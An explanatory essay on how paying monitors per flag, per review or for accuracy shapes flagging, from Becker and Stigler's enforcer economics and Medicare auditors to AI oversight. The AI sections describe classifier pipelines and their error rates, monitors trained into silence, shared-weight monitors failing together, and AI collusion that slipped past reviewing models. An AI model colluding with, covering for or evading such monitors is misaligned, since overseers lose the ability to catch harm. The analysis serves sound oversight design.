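# Paying Monitors per Flag, per Review or for Accuracy, and the Effects on AI Oversight

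## What a monitor does and three ways to pay one

In AI oversight, a monitor is a person or an AI model that inspects what another system produces and decides whether to report, or flag, it. Someone else, usually with more time or authority, then reviews the flagged item and decides what to do about it. AI companies use monitors to watch coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision), to catch users who want help with crimes, and to grade work that no human has time to read. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, as now the main oversight of the agents that developers run in-house.

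Whoever sets up a monitor, whom economists call the principal, has to decide what to reward it for. A human inspector may earn a fee for each violation found, a fee for each item inspected, or a sum that depends on how often the inspector's verdicts are right. An AI model in training for the same job receives a numerical score, which the principal can compute in any of these ways. The choice matters because some schemes that sound sensible push a monitor towards flagging nearly everything, and others towards flagging nothing.

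### From action to response

In AI oversight, a system acts, a monitor flags the action or passes it, a reviewer confirms or rejects the flag, and someone acts on the result. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a compact version of this process in the company's programming agent, Claude Code. When the agent proposes reading a file or editing one inside the project folder, the action goes straight through because it can do little harm. Riskier actions, such as shell commands, go to a classifier, a model that judges whether to block them. Its first pass answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err towards blocking. If that pass flags the action, a second pass reasons through the same material and upholds or drops the flag. If the flag stands, the agent receives a refusal with the reason and looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty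 in a session, the software stops the agent and calls a human.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain for the company's internal traffic. It starts with activation probes, small detectors that read a model's internal signals, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. At both companies, AI models do much of the reviewing.

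The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that monitoring prevents harm when it detects worrying behaviour and triggers a response, either an automatic safeguard or a human review. A flag prevents no harm unless it leads to a response, and people can review only a limited number of flags. The monitored system may also adapt to the monitor, or the two may collude so that both gain from a false report. The basic arithmetic of flags leaves out both of these complications and is difficult even without them.

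### Rare violations and false flags

A verdict can turn out in four ways. The monitor can flag a violation (a true flag), flag something acceptable (a false flag), pass a violation (a miss), or pass something acceptable, which is the most common outcome and goes unnoticed. The base rate is the share of all items that are violations. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. When violations are rare, a monitor that catches 90% of them can still have much lower precision.

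Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are violations, a base rate of 1%. A fairly good monitor catches 90 of them and also flags 5% of the 9,900 acceptable items. That makes 90 true flags and 495 false ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are real violations, is about 15%. Suppose a looser setting catches 98 violations but flags 20% of the acceptable items. The monitor then produces 98 true flags and 1,980 false ones, and its precision drops below 5%.

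| | Stricter monitor | Looser monitor | Monitor that never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 100 | 90 | 98 | 0 |
| False flags | 495 | 1,980 | 0 |
| Precision | 15.4% | 4.7% | undefined |
| Correct verdicts, of 10,000 | 9,495 | 8,018 | 9,900 |

The looser setting catches eight more violations but raises 1,485 more false flags, or about 186 per extra catch. That is far too many for spam in a comment section, but it may be acceptable when an agent is about to wipe a production database.

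Most of this comes from the base rate. If b is the base rate, r the recall and q the share of acceptable items that the monitor flags, then

precision = rb / (rb + q(1 − b)).

With b at 1%, acceptable items outnumber violations 99 to 1, so even a small q produces far more false flags than true ones. On a test set in which half the items are violations, the stricter monitor would have a precision of 95%, with 4,500 true flags and 250 false ones. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) objects to published test scores because benchmarks contain a far higher share of violations than any deployed monitor meets, which makes precision-based scores a poor guide to deployment. It also observes that operators choose a setting by how many flags their reviewers can handle, not by a precision target. In one earlier setup it describes, only 2% of an agent's runs could go to human review.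 That would allow 200 reviews for 10,000 items, but the stricter monitor raises 585 flags when b is 1%.

Measured figures can look much like the invented ones. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe on agents running on Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, in episodes where the agent might give in and leak information. The probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%) and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused. Only 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks. With only 38 leaks, the 82% is a rough figure, but the gap between 82% and 24% is too wide for sample size to explain.

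The harm from a false flag depends on what the flag triggers. If each flag sends one call to a reviewer, the flag rate per call determines the reviewer's workload. If a flag halts the whole agent, the relevant measure is the share of episodes with at least one flag, which was 59% in the same test. A much stricter threshold cut the flag rate in refusing episodes to 0.1% of calls, but the probe then caught only 21% of the leaks.

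Anthropic faced the same trade-off and published its error rates with and without a second pass. The first pass alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second pass added, the system blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones. At those rates, the second pass would remove about 800 false blocks in the 10,000-item example and let through about ten more violations. The 17% comes from only 52 real dangerous actions, so it could easily be off by several percentage points. Anthropic could also have tolerated more false blocks than most operators, because a false block in its design usually leads to one retry.

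### The probability at which to flag

A monitor seldom knows that an item is a violation. At best it has a probability, p, that the item is one. The monitor flags the item if p is above the flagging threshold, and the principal's costs determine what that threshold should be.

Write C_fa for the cost of a false flag: the reviewer's time, the delay, the irritation of someone who did nothing wrong. Write C_miss for the cost of a miss. Flagging an item costs (1 − p) × C_fa on average, and passing it costs p × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

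p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives this derivation and credits it to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1/51, just under 2%, so the principal should want a flag even on an item that is 98% likely to be fine.

Over-flagging means flagging at a lower threshold than the relative harm of misses and false flags justifies, so precision alone cannot reveal it. If a miss is as bad as 50 false flags, the stricter monitor's errors are equivalent to 995 false flags (495 actual false flags and ten misses) and the looser monitor's to 2,080. If a miss is as bad as 500 false flags, the totals are 5,495 and 2,980, so the looser monitor is better despite its low precision.

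People who build detectors disagree about whether a false alarm or a missed problem is worse, often rightly, because their detectors do different work. *From Data to Decision* (2025), on failures in optical networks, treats a missed failure as the worse error. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) assumes that accusing a good edit is worse than missing a bad one, and tests giving the false accusation from 1 to 50 times the weight of the miss. Above a weight of 30, the best threshold on its data was 1, where the detector could no longer tell good edits from bad.

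A monitor's verdicts can also be used to train another model. In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an AI critic that judges from screenshots whether an agent operating a phone or computer completed its task. The verdict becomes the agent's training reward. Approving a failed attempt, the equivalent of a monitor's miss, therefore trains the agent to repeat the failure. For this reason, Li and colleagues accept a critic that rejects somewhat more good work if it approves fewer failures and still recognises most successes.

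The monitor itself bears neither C_fa nor C_miss. It responds to its own pay. Say it earns w for each flag that the reviewer confirms, loses f for each flag that the reviewer rejects, and gets nothing for a pass. Flagging an item then brings in pw − (1 − p)f on average, which is positive when

p > f / (f + w).

This matches the principal's threshold only when f/w = C_fa/C_miss. A principal for whom a miss is 50 times as bad as a false flag should pay, for example, $50 for a confirmed flag and dock $1 for a rejected one. If the principal docked $50 instead, the monitor would not flag anything it thought had less than an even chance of being confirmed. The threshold depends only on the ratio, so paying $5 and docking ten cents would give the same threshold, though a human monitor might not search as carefully for $5.

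The formula relies on two assumptions that often fail. The first, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out, is that the monitor's probabilities are calibrated, so that a fifth of the items given a probability of 0.2 are violations. Scores that only rank items by suspicion are not enough. A principal with enough labelled examples can work around this by trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the lowest total loss. The second assumption is that the monitor does not give its top score too freely, and trying many thresholds cannot fix this. If a tenth of harmless runs share the highest score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least a tenth of harmless runs. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* states this limit in general form.

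The other assumption is that the reviewer is always right. If so, an equal reward and penalty put the threshold at 0.5. But if the reviewer wrongly confirms one in five of the flags on acceptable items, the monitor loses less on average from a bad flag, and its threshold falls to 0.375. If the reviewer wrongly confirms half of them, the threshold is zero.

### Per flag, per review, per correct verdict

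The crudest form of pay per detection is a sum for each flag, whether or not it holds up. The monitor's best policy is then to flag all 10,000 items. Paying only for confirmed flags does little to fix this. There is still no penalty, so f and the threshold are both zero, and any item with the slightest chance of being a violation is worth flagging. The monitor collects on all 100 violations, and the reviewer reads the other 9,900 items without finding any. The effort of writing up each flag does restrain a human monitor. If that effort is worth $1 and a confirmed flag pays $50, the monitor will not flag items with less than a 2% chance of being a violation. This restraint disappears if flags take no effort to write.

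Under pay per review, the monitor earns the same for every item it inspects, whatever the verdict. The scheme's attraction is that it removes the financial incentive to flag, but it also gives the monitor no financial reason to inspect carefully. A careful inspection takes longer than a glance and earns the same, and where a flag means paperwork, passing the item is quicker than flagging it.

Claude Code's users show how people can review requests without looking at them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the company also tested whether people would stop a dangerous one. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped one permission request for a plainly dangerous command. The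 testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They stopped the command 143 times (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The post promotes the company's own product. Developers at work may also do better than the testers, whose own projects were not at risk in the test environment. The experiment shows how little people may notice when nothing draws their attention to the verdict, but it did not vary the testers' pay, so we don't know how far a bonus for each catch would have helped.

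Pay by accuracy rewards verdicts that match a later check. If every correct verdict earns the same, a flag is correct with probability p and a pass with probability 1 − p, so the monitor flags only when p exceeds one half. That threshold is far too high for a principal who fears misses 50 times more than false flags. A monitor that never flags does no work, but it is right about 9,900 of 10,000 items and earns the most, because its accuracy is 99%, compared with 95% for the stricter monitor and 80% for the looser one.

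Li and colleagues found a real judge of this kind, except that the common verdict was failure. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge whether agents' attempts had succeeded, using an older method called DigiRL. It recognised none of the successes. Its accuracy on tasks on Apple computers was still 79.2%, because the agents had failed at most of them. On the full test set, where successes and failures were almost equal, its accuracy was 50.3%.

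The principal can fix this by paying more for a correct flag than for a correct pass. If a correct flag earns A and a correct pass earns B, the threshold becomes B/(A + B), and the principal can set it to suit the costs. With A at 50 and B at 1, the stricter monitor earns 13,905 units on the example, the looser one 12,820 and the silent one 9,900, which is the order a principal with those costs would want.

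Someone must still check which passes were correct, which is expensive. The stricter monitor passes 9,415 items, including ten misses, so a backcheck, an independent repeat of a random sample of the inspections, would have to cover about 940 passed items to expect to find one miss. Planting known violations among the items, as the vendor did with its dangerous command, is a cheaper way to measure recall, provided the monitor cannot tell them from real violations.

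### Reward in place of wages

An AI monitor's equivalent of pay is the score, or reward, it receives in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The monitor gives verdicts on many items, a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to make higher-scoring verdicts more likely in similar cases.

This is enough to reproduce the threshold. Suppose a tenth of a group of items that look alike to the model are violations. A confirmed flag scores 1, a rejected flag loses 0.05, and a pass scores nothing. Flagging then scores 0.1 − 0.045 = 0.055 on average, so training pushes the model to flag the whole group. If the penalty rises to 0.2, the average becomes 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08, and training pushes the model to pass them all. This can happen even if the model doesn't want the reward or know that there is one. *Reward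 is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner, makes this point by describing reward as chiselling grooves into an agent. Rewarding a model for picking up trash strengthens whatever in it recognises trash, seeks it and puts it away, which is different from making the model want reward. Whether some models will come to pursue reward for its own sake is disputed, but the threshold is the same either way.

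Training rewards differ from wages in several ways. Pay per review makes a human monitor less careful, because care is tiring and the fee doesn't depend on it. Giving a model the same score for every verdict leaves its flagging roughly as it was, because it gives training no basis for favoring one verdict over another. A human can also change their behavior as soon as they read a new contract, whereas changing the reward doesn't affect a model until someone trains it again.

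A trained monitor therefore keeps using the threshold and the violation rate it learned in training. If half the training items were violations and only 1% of the real ones are, its probabilities will be far too high unless something corrects them. An item with a 90% chance of being a violation in training has about an 8% chance in use, because the evidence is the same but the prior odds are 99 times lower. This error alone can make a monitor over-flag, even if its reward has exactly the right ratio of f to w.

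Principals can also move an AI monitor's threshold by telling it to be more or less cautious. The two passes in Anthropic's classifier receive the same input and differ only in their final instruction: one asks for a quick answer that leans towards blocking, and the other asks for careful reasoning. The different instruction and the extra reasoning it prompts account for the drop in false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%.

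## Paying enforcers by results: Becker and Stigler's 1974 proposal and the problem of collusion

The party being monitored may pay the monitor, as well as the principal. A restaurant owner with rats in the kitchen, for example, would pay an inspector not to report them. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed two ways for a government to counter such bribes. It could pay inspectors more than they would earn elsewhere and dismiss those it catches taking bribes. Or it could pay by results, and let whoever proves a violation keep the fine. They had police and regulators in mind, but the argument applies to any monitor who can profit from silence.

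### A salary worth keeping

Suppose an inspector who takes a bribe B has a chance d of losing both the bribe and the job. The job pays a premium over what the inspector could earn elsewhere. An honest inspector keeps the premium for certain, while a corrupt one gets the premium plus B, but only with probability 1 − d. Honesty pays at least as well when

premium ≥ B(1 − d)/d.

Olken's MIT teaching slides, *Corruption Lecture*, give this version of the model. The premium needed to make a $1,000 bribe unattractive is $1,000 if the government catches half of all bribes, $9,000 if it catches a tenth and $99,000 if it catches one in a hundred.

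Paying that premium gets expensive, so Becker and Stigler suggested selling the job. A new inspector would pay an entry fee equal to the premium and earn it back by staying honest. In theory, the government could then cut its audits to almost nothing and raise both the premium and the fee to compensate. Olken objects that a government holding large entry fees has a reason to dismiss inspectors who did nothing wrong.

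The best test of the wage idea in Olken's slides is a 2003 study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky of public hospitals in Buenos Aires. They compared what the hospitals paid for identical supplies before and during a crackdown on corruption that began in 1996. Prices fell by about 15% in the first nine months, when auditing was heaviest, and were still about 10% below their old level after auditing eased. Better-paid purchasing officers got clearly lower prices only in this later phase, when each extra 10% of pay relative to outside earnings was associated with prices about 2.5% lower. This fits the formula, because a good salary deters nobody when there are no audits and the job is safe, and most officers will behave under very heavy auditing whatever they earn.

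### The price of silence

Payment by results does not rely on the threat of dismissal. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) attributes to Becker and Stigler a version in which private people and firms would investigate and prosecute offences. They would keep the whole fine if they won and pay the defendant's legal costs if they lost.

Let F be the fine and w the monitor's reward for a flag. Once the monitor has found the violation, the violator would rather pay any bribe below F than pay the fine, and the monitor would rather take any bribe above w than file the flag. Any bribe between w and F therefore leaves both better off, and they have F − w to share. No such bribe exists if the monitor's reward is at least the whole fine.

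With a fine of $10,000 and a reward of $1,000, the violator and the monitor both gain from any bribe between those figures. If they settle on the midpoint, the violator pays $5,500, little more than half the intended penalty. A reward of $6,000 doesn't stop the bribery, but it raises the midpoint bribe to $8,000, which restores some deterrence. If the reward is $10,000, the monitor has nothing to gain by taking a bribe instead of reporting the violation.

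If the reward exceeds the $10,000 fine, a different fraud becomes possible. With a reward of $12,000, a monitor can arrange for someone to commit the offence, pay that person's fine and split the remaining $2,000 with them. *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* (Garoupa and Klerman, 2010) describes a case of this in English history. A law of 1744 promised ten shillings to anyone who brought a beggar before a magistrate. The beggar faced a few days in a house of correction, and many evidently thought a share of the reward was worth it. People all over the country arranged with beggars to catch them and divide the money.

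English rewards were more often too low. Informers, who prosecuted minor offences privately, typically received half the fine, and many took bribes instead. Elizabeth I and James I sometimes sold or granted one person the sole right to prosecute an offence. One of these monopolists, Sir Stephen Proctor, extracted so much money that James had to imprison him in the Tower of London. Where anyone could prosecute, notorious offenders sometimes refused to bribe an informer, because another could appear the next day. But if only one informer knew about the offence, the offender could still avoid prosecution by bribing him.

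Medieval judges found another way to make a bribe worthless. In the early thirteenth century, victims could prosecute crimes but received no reward for doing so, and they settled about 40% of their cases privately. Royal judges then began sending the abandoned cases to a jury anyway. Settlements became less common because they no longer protected the accused. But the number of these prosecutions also fell by more than half, since many victims had been prosecuting in the hope of a settlement. Similarly, if a principal stops bribes without offering monitors another reward, they may stop looking for violations.

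### Too much enforcement

Landes and Posner's main objection to Becker and Stigler's scheme concerns honest enforcers. It starts from a standard result in Becker's own work on the economics of punishment. A government can save money by setting high fines and catching few offenders, because fines cost very little to impose and catching people costs a lot. If an offence does $100 of harm, a $10,000 fine on one offender in a hundred deters as well as a $100 fine on every offender, at least for people who weigh only the average penalty.

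Private enforcers would earn the $10,000 fine for each offender they caught, so competing firms would enter the business as long as catching one more offender cost less than that. They would catch far more than one in a hundred. The government set the fine high to save on enforcement, but a high fine leads private enforcers to spend more. Landes and Posner show that this happens even at the best fine a government could choose under private enforcement.

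Taxing the enforcers, or paying them a bounty smaller than the fine, corrects over-enforcement but brings back bribery. If the fine is $10,000 and the bounty is $500, the offender and the enforcer both gain from any bribe between those amounts.

Landes and Posner defend the tax by replying that rival enforcers make a bribe less valuable, as they did for the English informers, and that a government can punish bribery directly. But they notice that if punishment can keep taxed private enforcers honest at moderate cost, it can do the same for salaried police, which makes Becker and Stigler's chief argument for private enforcement much weaker.

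A single enforcer paid for each violation it catches is likely to do less than competing enforcers would, because every offender it catches discourages others and so reduces its future income. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* argues that a government may be unable to get such an enforcer to monitor intensively, however large the reward.

Violators can also exploit the reward by reporting themselves. In Landes and Posner's example, a thief steals $10 worth of property at a time, has a 1% chance of being caught and faces a $1,000 penalty, so the expected penalty is $10 per theft. But if the thief can tell when an enforcer is closing in and turns himself in first, he collects a reward that cancels his penalty. He then only has to give back the $10, and the expected penalty falls to ten cents per theft. Barring offenders from the reward would not help much, because the thief could have a friend report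 him.

### Rewards for accusing the innocent

Every calculation so far assumes that the monitor flags only real violations. But the enforcer in Becker and Stigler's scheme earns the fine for any conviction, even if the defendant is innocent. Landes and Posner list ways to profit from this. The enforcer can invent an offence, blame the wrong person for a real one, talk someone into committing one, or let a planned crime go ahead because the completed crime carries a larger fine.

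They doubted that private enforcers would frame or entrap people more often than public ones. True accusations are usually easier to prove than false ones, so framing someone is normally a poor investment, and courts accept entrapment as a defence. Public police also frame people, which is why there are constitutional rules against it.

Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, worked out when framing pays. Suppose the authorities discover a false accusation with probability q, take back the reward and impose a penalty P on the monitor. The monitor gains w with probability 1 − q and loses P with probability q. Framing is therefore profitable when

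w > qP/(1 − q).

The calculation is the same as for the flagging threshold, except that this monitor knows the accused is innocent, so the only uncertainty is whether the reviewer will notice.

Polinsky and Shavell also add penalties to the bribery condition. If the authorities catch a bribe with probability s and fine the two parties a total of T, the reward needed to prevent bribery drops from F to F − sT. In their main example, the fine is $10,000 for the offence, for each party to a bribe, and for a monitor who frames someone. The government chooses how much to spend on catching each kind of corruption. Polinsky and Shavell then give violators more bargaining power, which makes bribes smaller, and give monitors fewer chances to frame people.

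| | Main example | Cheaper bribes, fewer chances to frame |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a bribe | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of catching a false accusation | 6% | 2% |
| Lowest reward that ends bribery | $8,000 | $9,600 |
| Highest reward at which framing doesn't pay | $638 | $204 |
| Best reward for the government | $638 | $9,600 |
| What goes wrong | Violators pay bribes of $7,546 | Innocent people pay $9,386 to avoid accusation |

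The lowest reward that stops bribery is more than ten times the highest reward that prevents framing. A monitor who takes a bribe to stay silent gives up the reward w, so a large w protects against bribes. But a monitor who frames someone collects the same w. Unless somebody checks the flag, the principal cannot pay more for true accusations without also paying more for false ones. A reward between the two limits prevents neither problem. At $5,000 in the main example, the monitor would take bribes from the guilty and also threaten the innocent, so the best reward is always at one of the two limits.

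The $9,386 is extortion. Once a monitor can profit by framing people, the threat is believable, and an innocent person will pay almost the whole $10,000 fine to avoid being framed. Extortion also weakens deterrence. If breaking the rule costs $1,000 on average but obeying it costs $200 in payments to corrupt monitors, the rule-breaker is only $800 worse off.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the government should not punish extortion, because a monitor who can no longer safely take the money will file the false accusation instead, leaving the innocent person worse off. They admit that this conclusion could change if framing took effort to set up, or if some monitors were bluffing.

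The solution is better checking. For an $8,000 reward to be safe in the main example, the authorities would have to discover 44% of false accusations instead of 6%. Landes and Posner's optimism about the courts depends on such a threshold, because framing someone is unprofitable only if the chance of discovery is high enough for the size of the reward. Whether that much checking is practical depends on the work. An auditor's claim about a hospital bill may take hours to verify, while a program can sometimes test a claim about a software bug in seconds.

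### Hiding the monitor's pay

A violator needs to know roughly what a monitor would accept in order to offer the right bribe. Ortner and Chassang (2016), in *Making Corruption Harder*, propose to remove that knowledge by varying monitors' pay at random and telling each monitor's pay only to that monitor.

Their monitor earns a wage and loses it if the principal discovers a false report. Suppose a firm gains $1,000 by dumping waste, prosecution would cost it $4,000, and the principal discovers half of all false reports. A monitor with wage w then loses w/2 on average by lying, and accepts any bribe above that. To stop the dumping with a fixed wage, the principal has to pay $2,000, so that the lowest acceptable bribe is $1,000, the firm's entire gain.

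The principal could instead pay a quarter of the monitors $2,000 and the rest nothing beyond what they could earn elsewhere. If the firm offers $1,000, every monitor will accept, but the firm makes no profit. If it offers a few dollars, three quarters of monitors will accept and the other quarter will report it. A one-in-four risk of a $4,000 penalty also costs the firm $1,000 on average. Neither offer makes the dumping worthwhile, and the average wage falls from $2,000 to $500. Spreading wages more finely between zero and $2,000 lowers the average to about $274. In general, the two-wage scheme saves at least half the cost whenever the penalty is at least twice the gain from the offence.

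The monitor might try to undo this by revealing its wage to the firm. But a low-paid monitor would get a larger bribe by claiming a high wage, so the firm has no reason to believe any figure the monitor gives. In Ortner and Chassang's model, adding a second monitor has a limited effect when everyone's pay is known, because bribing two monitors costs the same as bribing one with twice as much at stake.

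Random pay does not always help. Some monitors find taking a bribe distasteful or frightening, and violators already can't tell how strongly a given monitor feels. Depending on how these feelings vary across monitors, extra uncertainty about pay can make bribery easier. Ortner and Chassang give a sufficient condition for random pay to be worthwhile, which is that under fixed pay, the best bribe for the violator to offer is no more than half of what the violator would lose if prosecuted. Paying people differently for the same job also raises a question of fairness. The principal can get the same effect by varying how closely it checks each monitor, which may cause fewer complaints.

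A principal can't judge a new pay scheme by the number of reports, because a drop could mean either fewer violations or more bribes to suppress reports. Ortner and Chassang instead compare monitors who earn different amounts under the same scheme. These monitors all face violators who make the same choices, so if those at one pay level report more, they are refusing more bribes. Moving the budget slightly towards the pay levels with more reports will then reduce violations.

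### When the monitor is an AI model

An AI agent usually has no money to offer an AI monitor, but the monitor may have a reason to stay silent without a bribe. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent and its monitor together, and gives both a point whenever the agent finishes its task. If a correct flag stops the task and earns the monitor only 0.3 of a point, the monitor scores higher by staying silent, so training will make silence more likely. The developer's scoring has put the monitor in the position of the inspector whose reward is smaller than the bribe.

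Raising the reward for flags above one point would fix this, but it would carry the same risk of false accusations that Polinsky and Shavell describe. A developer has a better option that governments lack, because it sets the rewards for both the agent and the monitor. It can leave the agent's success out of the monitor's score, so that the two have no gain to share.

Having the same company develop both the monitor and the AI it monitors can have a similar effect, even if the two are rewarded separately. A company that loses customers when its monitor interrupts its product has a reason to set the flagging threshold high, much as a factory that hires its own pollution auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends that the team tuning agents for performance not control the thresholds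 for detecting misconduct.

If an agent treats a dangerous shortcut as acceptable, a monitor with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts inside a model) may well do the same, without any exchange between the two. This is a practical concern because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Such agreement is also hard to distinguish from collusion. Idowu and colleagues point out that agents with the same training data can behave alike without coordinating, and that agents can learn to collude without anything inside them that corresponds to knowing it. They recommend using models of different designs from different providers. A second monitor with the same weights adds less protection than a second human inspector, because whatever gets past one copy will probably get past the other.

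Idowu and colleagues go through five kinds of measure that people use against collusion and look for an equivalent of each in systems of many AI agents:

- **Sanctions** become negative rewards, loss of tools or exclusion from the system. In one simulation they cite, a growing penalty on pricing programs brought collusion close to zero.
- **Leniency and whistleblowing** become immunity for the first agent to report a scheme, or a bounty for flagging another agent.
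- **Monitoring and auditing** become complete logs, dedicated overseer models and random audits.
- **Market design** becomes limits on what agents can say to one another, changing pseudonyms and a regular supply of new agents.
- **Governance** becomes outside audits, rotation of models and a human who can shut the system down.

Most of these proposals still need testing, and they share the old difficulties. A bounty for verified flags gives agents a reason to accuse their competitors falsely, and checking the accusations could cost more than the scheme saves. If immunity is too generous, agents could take turns colluding and reporting each other, much like the beggars of 1744 and their captors. Becker and Stigler's well-paid inspector has no obvious AI equivalent. The threat of dismissal works on a person who would have to live without the salary, but a developer can copy, reset or slightly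 alter an agent at almost no cost and put it back to work under a new name.

Ortner and Chassang's random pay would also need adapting, because training responds to the average reward, and varying the reward from one training example to the next would achieve little. A developer would instead have to train several monitors with different rewards and assign one at random, without letting the agent know which. The random audits and rotation that Idowu and colleagues suggest serve the same purpose, since an agent can't easily learn what a monitor will let through if the monitor keeps changing.

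Telling agents that someone is watching is much cheaper than any of this. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested it on two sellers in a simulated market, both run by a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The sellers set prices for 300 rounds with instructions to maximise profit and no way to talk to each other. The price would have been $1.47 under full competition and $1.93 under perfect collusion. The experimenters scored collusion by profit, with 0 for the competitive level and 1 for the monopoly level.

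| What the sellers were told or faced | Average price | Collusion score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 (±0.14) |
| Behaviour will be monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 (±0.18) |
| Thoughts will be monitored | $1.72 | 0.44 (±0.23) |
| Both will be monitored | $1.57 | 0.28 (±0.15) |
| Fines from a "Warden" model | $1.64 | 0.39 (±0.22) |

The warning about behaviour lowered the price by five cents, leaving it well above the competitive level. The intervals overlap so much that the true effect could be close to zero. The warning about thoughts did not change the score. The warnings were only sentences in a prompt, with no inspection or penalty behind them, so the result is weak evidence of how agents would respond to monitoring that had consequences.

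The Warden, another copy of the model, could impose fines, but these generally came to only a few per cent of profits, while collusion was raising profits by about 23% over the competitive level. Collusion was therefore still worthwhile after the fines.

The sellers were rivals and neither monitored the other, so the experiment doesn't measure how readily a monitor would cover for an agent. It does bear on how a reviewer might detect collusion. The experimenters altered the model's internal activity while it reasoned, which moved the collusion score from 0.01 to 0.78. Another model that read the sellers' written reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout, and six other models detected the change no better. A reviewer who looked for collusion only in the reasoning would have missed it, but the prices showed it clearly.

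## Medicare's recovery auditors, paid a share of what they find

Medicare, the US government's health insurer for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, pays one group of auditors much as Becker and Stigler proposed. These recovery auditors are private companies that review bills Medicare has already paid, look for overpayments and keep a percentage of the money Medicare gets back. Hospitals and other providers can appeal, and an auditor that loses must refund its fee. Even so, false flags can still be profitable, because providers leave many findings unchallenged.

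### The programme and its fees

Medicare's traditional programme handles more than a billion claims a year. *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, puts the programme's improper payments at $28.8 billion in fiscal 2025, or 6.6% of total payments. The estimate comes from a random sample of about 37,500 claims. Missing or inadequate paperwork accounts for 68% of the improper payments, and only some of the rest are fraud.

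Two companies currently hold the five recovery audit contracts issued by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. By law, CMS can pay them only out of the money they recover. It pays its other claim reviewers for the cost of their work, according to *Claim Review Programs Could Be Improved with Additional Prepayment Reviews* (2016), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO.

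When the programme went national, the fees ranged from 9% to 12.5%, according to Eli's Hospice Insider's *Get To Know Your Recovery Audit Contractor*. The latest terms, in CMS's *Statement of Work (SOW)* for the three contracts it awarded in April 2025, include no base rate, but the worked examples use 13% and 15%. CMS's *Appendices* to its annual report show $72.9 million in fees for fiscal 2022, the latest year with full figures. That is about 14% of the $507 million in payments the auditors corrected, though some of the fees may relate to other years' corrections.

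Medicare has tightened its rules on auditors' fees. In a trial from 2005 to 2008, auditors could keep their fees on some findings that providers later overturned. In the national programme, they must repay the fee if the provider wins at any level of appeal. Under the current contract, they also can't bill for a contested finding until the provider has lost at the first two levels.

CMS also limits what the auditors may review. It approves each topic in advance, caps the number of records they can request and sets lower caps for providers whose claims usually pass review. Auditors can't review claims more than three years old or select a claim just because it is expensive. Nurses, therapists or certified coders must make the judgements that depend on medical records, and any use of AI needs CMS's approval.

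### Why a refund is not enough

Suppose an auditor with a 12% fee flags a $5,000 claim that it knows is proper. The fee is $600. If the hospital has a 50% chance of appealing and a 70% chance of winning an appeal, the auditor loses the fee with probability 0.35. Its expected fee is therefore

$600 × (1 − 0.35) = $390.

Without the refund rule, the auditor would keep the whole $600. The refund takes away the gain when the hospital wins, but it leaves the auditor no worse off than if it had passed the claim. The penalty f in the threshold formula is therefore still zero, so even a very doubtful flag is worth making.

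To remove the profit, CMS would have to charge a penalty on top of the refund. The size of that penalty depends heavily on how many providers appeal:

| Chance that the provider appeals | Expected fee after refunds | Extra penalty per reversal that removes the profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $180 | $257 |
| 50% | $390 | $1,114 |
| 10% | $558 | $7,971 |
| 2% | $592 | $42,257 |

Appeals can cost the auditor money. The current contract requires it to appear as a full party in at least half of the cases that reach a judge, at the third level of appeal. If defending an appeal costs $300 on average, the auditor's expected gain in the example falls from $390 to $240, and the delay in receiving the fee lowers its value slightly more. Neither reduction applies if the provider doesn't appeal. A hospital with a 70% chance of winning back $5,000 has good reason to appeal, but on a $200 claim it can expect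 to recover only $140, which may not cover the cost of the paperwork. The auditor therefore risks least when it wrongly flags small claims, although it earns only $24 on each.

The contract's accuracy bonus works more like a penalty. An independent contractor checks the auditor's findings every month, and each percentage point of accuracy above 95% adds 0.2 percentage points to the auditor's fee. Perfect accuracy therefore adds one percentage point, less than the 1.5 points that auditors can earn for reviewing claims within six months of payment.

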